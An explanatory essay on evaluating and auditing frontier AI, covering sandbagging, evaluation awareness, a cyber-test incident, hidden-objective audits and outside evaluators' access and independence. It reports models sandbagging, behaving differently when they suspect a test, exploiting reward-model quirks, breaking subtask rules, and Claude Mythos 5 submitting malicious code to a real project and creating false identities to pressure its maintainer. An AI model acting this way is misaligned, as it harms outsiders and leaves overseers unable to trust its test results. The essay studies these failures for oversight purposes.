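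Further training worked much better. Even a very small amount of training on correct answers consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

How much that ambiguity matters depends on the developer's argument. For an inability argument, the developer can use the score after training. If some of the improvement is new learning, the score overestimates the model's original ability, which is the safer error. For a trustworthiness argument, the developer has to know whether the model concealed its ability, because a model that conceals things from its testers probably shouldn't be trusted.

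The training remedy also may not always work. People taught these models to sandbag, and a model that learned to do so by itself might sandbag differently. Testers need correct answers to train on, which may not exist for the most dangerous tasks. The answers also have to suit the system, as in Balesni and colleagues' physics example. Outside evaluators can use the method only if the developer lets them train the model.

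Without that kind of check, even a small change in a score can be hard to explain. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than their predecessors on some biological tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this made him worry about sandbagging, but a side effect of other training or ordinary noise would explain a small drop at least as well.

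### Noticing a test and acting on it

An alignment test is supposed to show whether a model will behave as its developers intend when it could do otherwise. The AI Security Institute has called this a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring capability. The model may recognise the test and behave better than usual.

That worry assumes both that the model recognises the test (evaluation awareness) and that it behaves differently as a result. If a model recognises a test but behaves as it would have anyway, the result is still good evidence. To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only whether the model takes it for a test.

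In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what models' written reasoning said about whether the situation was a test, then let the models continue. The models covertly broke rules less often when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more often when it didn't. The same year, Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising an artificial situation, and the model misbehaved more in some tests. Awareness of being tested therefore changed the behaviour of at least some models, but testers can't use either result to correct another model's score.

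Evidence about the newest models is mostly observational. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Among Anthropic's later models, the rate was 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

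Some of this apparent progress may be real, but the later Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say with confidence how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

The 2 per cent figure counts only suspicions that Mythos 5 wrote down, so it may understate how often the model recognised the test. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have recognised the test earlier without writing it down, and we can't tell which from the written suspicions alone.

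Models can also notice that their surroundings are artificial without guessing that the test is about alignment. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, yet it still attacked outsiders in about a third. This could make the test exaggerate the danger rather than understate it, since a model that believes nobody is really there may do things it wouldn't do to a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence when the model has said that it is in a simulation, because some models say the same thing when the situation is real.

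OpenAI researchers compared real work with similar test cases, looking at models that reason a lot about how someone will test or grade them. Those models heeded warnings more often in real work, according to the news outlet RBC-Ukraine. If that holds more widely, some tests make models look worse than they are, which complicates the usual worry that tests make them look better. But the test cases weren't identical to the real work, and the comparison doesn't show that the models behaved differently because they suspected a test.

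Evaluation awareness is becoming hard to avoid, whichever way it biases the results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

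Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the 96 per cent doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently as a result. The easiest way to find out would be to compare runs in which the model was suspicious with runs in which it wasn't, but 100 runs would include only about four without suspicion. Even if none of those four failed, the failure rate among unsuspecting runs could be as high as 53 per cent, by the same formula as in the billing agent's tests. Those four might also be unusual in other ways, since something about them failed to arouse suspicion.

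Testers can make the test more realistic or, as in the 2025 experiments, change the model's beliefs. But doing so alters the model's reasoning or internal activity, so the model they test is no longer quite the one that people will use.

### Three sources of evidence with different blind spots

OpenAI's answer in December 2026 was to stop relying on any one kind of test. According to an account described by RBC-Ukraine, the company draws evidence about alignment from fixed tests, observation of real use, and adversarial audits in which AI agents search for bad behaviour.

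Fixed tests stay the same, so a developer can use them to compare one model with the next, notice when something has got worse and check that a repair has worked. However, they cover only the risks and settings that somebody has already thought of, and models can learn to recognise them. Observing real use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it starts after people have begun relying on the system, and it may contain few examples of the rare situations that matter most.

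Like a red team, the AI auditors look for failures that ordinary use and fixed tests don't reveal. Their findings depend on their methods, access and resources, and can't show how often the same failure would occur in practice.

For the billing firm, this might mean running the same 500 repairs on every new version, reading a random sample of the changes the agent makes at work, and using a second agent to try to make the first break its rules. If the second agent gets the first to delete a file by planting a misleading comment in the code, the firm can add that case to the fixed tests and search its records for similar real comments.

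OpenAI argues that the three methods together are more convincing than any one alone. That seems right as long as they fail for different reasons, which won't always be the case. If a language model and its auditor both classify a particular shortcut as harmless, the auditor won't report it. The fixed tests may well miss it too if the same company wrote them with the same assumptions. A person reading the sample of real changes might notice the shortcut, but only if it is in the sample.

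### What realism costs

Testers who want to see realistic behaviour have a strong reason to test models in real environments. Until the summer of 2026, AISI routinely gave models live internet access during cyber tests, because a capable human attacker would have it. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most a model could do.

In July it used these settings to compare two simulated networks, in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project unconnected to the test, then created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI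 found no resulting real-world harm, but it concluded that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had given the model the internet connection, so it had not escaped from a sealed environment. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. This only partly explains why it broke them, since it also did so in runs where it had everything it needed.

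Both AISI and Anthropic later replayed the incident in simulation. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, AISI added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's progress notes. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run that AISI observed. Yet when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly, it usually said that continuing would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

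When asked about such an attack, this model showed fairly good judgement, but that judgement didn't determine what it did in the middle of a long task. Anyone who had tested it only with such questions would have been wrongly reassured.

Anthropic's replays suggest that it mattered a great deal when the model received information about real people. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). A warning about harm to real people, placed in the notes before the attack began, cut that to 13 per cent (Infobae, *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real*, 2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised that to 5 per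 cent. This fits AISI's result, because AISI added its information when the attack was already well advanced.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) assessed the company's own model. It called the model's use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", which Anthropic had not seen in any internal evaluation. It also found that the model was pursuing the task it had been given, not a goal of its own. Anthropic described a kind of momentum, in which the model read its notes on earlier steps and became convinced that the plan was already sound. AISI's investigators reached a similar view. They found that the model's clearly invalid inferences all favoured the conclusion that let it continue, which was that the maintainer was simulated. Both accounts depend heavily on what the model wrote about its own reasoning, which may not be a faithful record.

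The live internet connection revealed dishonesty that Anthropic's internal tests had missed, though a fully simulated test might have revealed the same tendency without involving a stranger. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it is building narrower network controls and live monitoring that should preserve some of the realism.

Its follow-up experiments used no live internet, so nobody outside could come to harm. But this also limited the results. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the incident because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust its behavior.

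## What does an independent evaluator add?

The billing firm can read the test results its agent's developer publishes, but it can't tell whether the developer also ran tests that went badly or ignored a warning from its own staff. A third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests a system or reviews the developer's evidence, may be able to find out. That depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see, and the firm benefits only if the evaluator is allowed to publish what it learns.

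### Testing, reviewing and auditing

An outsider could test the agent, perhaps with hostile bug reports that the developer never tried. She could read the developer's safety case and check whether the evidence supports the claims. Or she could audit the company, and might discover that its managers waive the tests whenever a release is running late. She would find different problems in each job, because even a skilled attack on the agent won't reveal that managers waive tests, and reading only minutes and policies won't show her that the agent leaks customer records.

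*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes how the Forum's members use outside testers and reviewers. Outside testers may choose their own methods, which the Forum calls a robustness assessment. They may also provide skills or staff that the developer lacks. That can improve the developer's tests, but it adds little independent evidence, because the outsiders are then helping to produce work that someone else should check.

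Reviewing, which the Forum calls confirmation, can mean repeating the developer's tests. Reviewers rarely have time to repeat them all, so they concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. They can also study a test's design to see, for example, whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real offensive skill or only a talent for puzzles. Reviewers who study only the design will miss mistakes made in running the test. They can also follow the argument from the results to the decision, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

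Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. Their audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models, partly because a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

METR has done work of all these kinds. Its list of updates for 2026 includes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports, and two exercises that come closer to auditing a company. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, another METR employee did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit,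 and they also found weaknesses. The companies had strong reasons to find these weaknesses themselves, so the exercises are fairly direct evidence that outsiders add something.

### What each kind of access lets an outsider check

An evaluator with only a customer account can do little more than a diligent customer could. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and note that evaluators often get too little of all three. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

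The table shows what each kind of access would add in the case of the billing agent.

| Access | What an evaluator can check | What she still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the agent fails on tasks that she chooses | Why it failed, or whether the model or a separate filter refused a request |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working on a task | Whether the agent misread an instruction, planned a shortcut or suspected a test | Anything it didn't write down |
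| Weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with permission to train further | Whether more training brings out hidden ability, and what the internal activity suggests | Which part of the original training caused the behaviour |
| Training data | Whether the test answers were in it, and whether it rewarded bad habits | Whether the developer's staff follow its policies |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | Whether the developer left out bad results or overruled its own experts | Whatever nobody recorded or mentioned |

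The kinds of access support one another. If the agent passes all 500 repairs, an evaluator can't tell from queries alone whether it worked out the fixes or remembered them, but a search of the training data might answer that question in an afternoon. If the agent's score on a dangerous task is suspiciously low, an evaluator with the weights could check for sandbagging by training it further.

An independent evaluator with access to internal documents can learn what the developer's own critics thought. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and a draft of a review by an internal team. METR also received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. An evaluator who reads an internal criticism can ask what the company did about it, a question that someone who had seen only the finished report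 would not know to ask.

The access an evaluator is promised may be less useful in practice. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes an investigation at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. Researchers with less time, or less knowledge of what the set should contain, might have worked from the incomplete one without realizing it. Short visits also limit what an evaluator can test. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to get through the Zero Energy network, so an evaluator with two days could have watched only about one run.

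Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. If an evaluator runs her private questions through the developer's own system, the developer could keep them and train the next model on them. Her test would then measure that model's memory of the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside evaluation protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

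### Four teams look for a hidden objective

A 2025 experiment gives some idea of how much access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a secret aim and then asked other researchers to find it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. The team used invented documents to teach the model about supposed quirks of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish.

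The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the quirks and not to reveal why. In later tests it also exploited quirks it had only read about. It seemed to have learned both a list of tricks and the general aim of doing whatever the graders would like.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams used several methods, including attacks meant to make the model reveal its aim, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. These methods work well together because an odd pattern in the model's activity or answers gives a team something to search for in the data.

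A customer who saw only the fourth team's report would have been badly misled, even though it was true that skilled people had looked hard and found no hidden aim.

The experiment is too small to show how much each kind of access contributed. Only one team worked from queries alone, and it might have failed even with more access. The other three had both weights and data, so we can't separate the effects of the two. The data were also unusually helpful because they contained documents describing the quirks that the model exploited. A model that picked up a bad aim by accident might have no such documents. In a follow-up, people who already knew the answer tried eight techniques and got useful evidence from some that only needed queries. So it may be possible to find such an aim with queries alone, but it's much easier when you already know what it is.

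### How much confidence can an audit give?

Two audits may reach the same favourable conclusion even if one auditor checked the company's records and the other took its word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. The level grades confidence in the audit's findings rather than the company itself, so an audit at a high level could well conclude that the company is dangerous.

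At AAL-1, the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the best of existing practice. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. For the billing firm, this might mean that the auditor reads the original test logs and asks the developer's staff which tests they dropped, instead of reading only the developer's summary.

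At AAL-3, the auditor would assume even less and would cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues thought neither level was technically or organisationally feasible yet, and called for research and trial audits to make them so.

AAL-4 is hard to achieve because the auditor has to rule out deception. Suppose that a developer gives her a model, its logs and a tour of its data centre. She would still have to establish that customers use this same model, that nobody removed entries from the logs, and that the company isn't training something else on computers it hasn't mentioned. Interviews won't settle any of this if the interviewees are lying. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI tools could analyse material too sensitive for the company to hand over, and report only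 the result. The auditor would then need a reason to trust the tool, and to believe that the company had given it the right material.

The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessors a much narrower role than Brundage and colleagues do. Its 2025 guide leaves out broader auditing and regulatory compliance. Under the guide, outside assessment can complement a company's internal work but does not replace it, and developers engage assessors at the times and depths they think most useful. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, auditors could set their own criteria and would follow problems beyond the original scope. The Forum's approach is easier to carry out now, and its member companies know their systems better than anyone, but it lets the company being assessed decide how deep the assessment goes.

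Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that it is too early to talk of auditing, at least for the danger that people lose control of AI, because companies' claims about that danger are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for evidence. That seems right where no precise claim exists. But the billing firm's claim about one change in a thousand is precise enough to audit, and so is a company's claim that it monitors all of its internal agents.

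### METR's look inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is an outside assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examines whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR combined this with published evidence and the results of its own tests, then sorted the facts into means (which harmful actions agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR wrote a private report for each company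 and a public report, and the companies approved which of their non-public facts could appear in the public one.

METR concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so its conclusion shouldn't reassure anyone about the agents of December. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

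Customers could not have done this work, and a single company could not have done it for its competitors. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports to companies for approval. But METR also admits that the pilot was not designed to hold anyone firmly to account. Any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew because it disliked what METR was finding.

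### Six researchers with company laptops

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and let six METR employees work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

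Outsiders don't know which documents to ask for, and having evaluators work inside the company should help with that. An evaluator who sits in the building may hear at lunch about a memo that a visitor wouldn't know to request. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the aim as narrowing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands.

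Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The terms differ most in who controls publication.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Does the company approve publication? |
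|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Leading internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public answers | Not of the whole report, but of any non-public information about the company |
| Anthropic's first tier | What a narrow investigation needs | Yes |
| Anthropic's second tier | More of the company's information | No, but it can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Anthropic's third tier | Roughly what an employee in risk assessment sees | No, with similar terms for redaction |

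Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. That goes beyond the AAL-1 practice of January and looks closer to AAL-2. It is still far from AAL-4, because the six rely on what Anthropic's own systems record and what its staff tell them. METR has yet to publish an assessment from this arrangement, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

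### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish?

When judging an evaluator's independence, it is more useful to ask what happens to them if they report something the company dislikes than whether they are honest, because honest people also respond to incentives.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. If a company can replace a harsh evaluator with a gentle one, the gentle ones will get more of the work, even if nobody asks them to soften a finding. For example, Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the present review, so SecureBio has a reason not to displease Anthropic, though nothing suggests that this has affected SecureBio's work. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

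Payment creates a similar problem in financial auditing, where the company being audited usually pays the auditor. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

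METR still depends on AI companies for access, which money can't replace. They let it use their models for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. More importantly, if Anthropic took back the six laptops, METR could not do the same work from outside. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside, whether or not anyone says so.

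The companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. But The Indian Express reported that, according to two people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Reuters, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. One evaluator said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

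Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a type of contract already in use that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

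More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions, including control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable. An evaluator who works at several AI companies could carry valuable ideas from one to another, and could attract thieves. METR explained in February 2026 that it sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses.

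Some of the remedies would damage the evaluation, though. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. But METR has asked for private interviews with staff, and an engineer with doubts about a release might not voice them in front of a colleague.

Secrecy is hardest to resolve when the confidential facts are also the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This project was separate from the work of the six embedded staff. The researchers saw internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees, but had no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the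 evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

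McCandlish may be right about the details, but the public still loses a good deal when evidence is redacted. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra warns about this. When evaluators publish their evidence and methods rather than only a verdict, other scientists can tell careful evaluators from careless ones, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly one.

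### Too friendly, or too few?

Critics of these arrangements worry that evaluators will come to share the interests of the companies they examine, which economists call capture. METR supplies some of the best evidence for this concern. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the *Frontier Risk Report*, including its offer of a silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which a customer choosing between them might have wanted. After the investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they wrote and redacted their account.

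METR stands by its conclusions in both cases, and its record doesn't look like that of a captured organisation. In May 2026 METR publicly concluded that a section of one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. It is reassuring that METR kept its access after criticising Anthropic publicly, but this doesn't show whether METR has held back other criticisms to avoid a dispute.

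I think METR's admissions count in its favour, since a captured evaluator would have little reason to make them. The pressures they describe would also affect any other evaluator in the same position, including those that never mention such pressures. Replacing METR with a stricter organisation would do little good while companies can still choose their evaluators and end their access.

The other common complaint is that there are too few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Krell replied that those banks get teams with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping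 up with internal documents and still leave much unread, but he prefers the arrangement to none. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week.

Whether six is too few depends on what they are trying to show. As with red teaming, a small team can prove that a problem exists, as a single METR employee did with Anthropic's monitoring. A small team's report that all is well is much weaker evidence, because the team may not have had time to examine the part of the company where a serious problem lies. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and that description will matter more than the verdict if the six find nothing seriously wrong.

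## How is audit evidence judged?

Suppose the billing agent's developer hands an auditor a spreadsheet with 500 rows, each marked "passed". She can't tell from the spreadsheet whether the agent passed 500 tests, let alone whether the firm can trust the agent with invoices. Financial auditors have the same problem when a company gives them a list of customers who owe it money, and they follow written rules for deciding how much to rely on such a list.

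In the United States, many of these rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies. PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach her conclusions, including anything that contradicts the company's account. The evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is of good enough quality.

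### Enough evidence, of the right kind

An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a serious error is high, and less when each piece is strong. But more evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality. For example, if a grader never detects a particular kind of failure, extra passes from it don't show that the failure is absent.

Appropriate evidence has to be relevant and reliable. To be relevant, it must bear on the error that the auditor is worried about. If she suspects that a company has hidden some of its debts, she should look, for example, at bills it paid after the end of the year, because the hidden debts won't be on its books. Similarly, an inability argument fails if the tests understate what a model can do, so its auditor should study the model's failures and find out whether it lacked time, tools or willingness. The billing firm is worried that the score overstates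 the agent's skill, so its auditor should start with the tests the agent passed.

The reliability of evidence depends on its source. The PCAOB generally ranks evidence from knowledgeable outsiders above evidence from the company alone, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence she obtains indirectly, and originals above copies. For the billing agent, the auditor would get the most reliable evidence by rerunning the tests herself, followed by reading the original logs and, last, the spreadsheet.

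If she relies on the spreadsheet, she must check that it is accurate and complete, or test the developer's controls over it. To check accuracy, she can pick some rows and find the matching logs. To check completeness, she has to start from the records of the developer's computers and see whether every test run appears in the spreadsheet. If the developer ran the 500 tests four times and reported only the best run, the accuracy check would find nothing wrong.

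The auditor may reasonably go straight to the 20 most suspicious passes, but if five of them turn out to be faulty, she can't conclude that a quarter of all the passes are. She needs a random sample to estimate that share.

The standard also warns that asking a company's staff is not enough on its own to show that a control works. Watching them has limits too, because people may do a job differently when an auditor is present. The standard's example is staff counting stock, but some AI models may likewise behave differently when they are observed.

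### Which errors matter, and how sure is the auditor?

Every large set of accounts contains errors. An error is material if it could change the decision of a reasonable person who relies on the accounts.

Two Anthropic documents about Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, contain an example of an immaterial error. The system card gives the model's score on a set of AI research tasks as 0.6124, while the *Risk Report* (2026) gives it as 0.613. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a certain dangerous level of ability, and both figures are above that. An error 25 times as large could have moved the score below 0.6. On another test, the model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming problems, just below the threshold of 22.5. If the grader had wrongly rejected two correct solutions in each run, that error would have been material.

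Financial auditors can usually express materiality as a sum of money. AI auditors have no common unit for comparing a wrong invoice with a leaked customer record, so they have to decide what is material for each claim separately.

Auditors also distinguish between two levels of assurance. An audit of annual accounts aims for *reasonable* assurance, which is high but not absolute. The auditor states that the accounts are fair in all material respects. A review of quarterly accounts gives only *limited* assurance. The reviewer mostly asks questions and compares figures, then states that she is not aware of any material changes the accounts need. This statement is much weaker, because more work might have revealed some.

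An auditor who says of the billing agent, "we read the developer's report and found nothing to contradict it," would be giving limited assurance. Reasonable assurance that the agent causes fewer than one invoice error per thousand changes would require evidence that can show the rate is that low. A customer who reads only the word "reviewed" on the developer's website may not notice the difference between the two.

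### What a test should leave behind

An auditor can trace a test score the way an accountant traces a sale back to an order, a delivery note and a payment, but only if the testers kept records.

The first is the configuration: the exact model version, its instructions and tools, the limits on time and computing, and the active filters. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run faster. Its best speedup was 190-fold with the company's standard software around the model and 427-fold with experimental software. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup, which lies between the two results, so someone who saw only one of them could easily misjudge the model.

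The testers should also keep the raw transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. The same system card reports that Opus 4.6 consistently broke the rules of two subtasks in that exercise, and nobody could have learned this from the speed of the finished code.

The auditor also has to check the grader. She could ask engineers to regrade a random 50 of the billing agent's 500 passes without telling them the original result. If they find one faulty repair, the best estimate is that about ten of the 500 are faulty. That estimate is very rough, but it would be hard to reconcile with a claimed error rate of one in a thousand.

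Finally, she should try to reproduce the result. Language models vary their answers, so a second run need not match the first exactly. But suppose the agent passes 500 out of 500 in the developer's run and 493 out of 500 in hers. If its true failure rate were the same both times, all seven failures would fall in her run only about 1 time in 130, so she should ask what changed between the runs.

### A checklist for published results

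Most readers never see these records, only a system card, which may give a score without explaining how the developer obtained it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, although some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders.

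| Group | What the developer should disclose, among other things |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the test concerns, and which results would rule it in or out |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the methods used to bring out its ability |
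| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test and who they were, or why there was no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have falsified it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

Each omission can make a result misleading. For example, if a developer tests a model only with its safeguards on, a low score may mean that the model refused to answer, so it will look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Developers also need to explain changes that improve a test. OpenAI once turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into a harder one with open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can make a test more useful, but outsiders can't follow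 it unless the developer documents it well.

The criteria on interpretation are the most demanding. If a developer chooses its danger threshold after seeing the score, it can always choose one that the model hasn't reached. STREAM therefore calls for developers to report what result would have changed their minds, and whether they wrote that down before seeing the score.

STREAM assesses how tests are reported, so a developer could meet the standard by describing a useless test perfectly. The description would still help, because experts could see from it that the test was useless. Where details might help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The first version of STREAM covers only fixed sets of questions, so it doesn't apply to red teaming or to the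 kind of evidence Anthropic relied on for its most contested claim about Opus 4.6.

### How METR grades a risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how outsiders judge this evidence. METR picks out each report's main claims and assesses them in three ways. *Adequacy of information* is whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly, without leaving ambiguities it could easily have resolved. *Analytical rigour* is whether the reasoning supports the claim and is stated with the right amount of confidence. *Agreement* is whether METR thinks the claim is well supported, by the report or by anything else METR knows.

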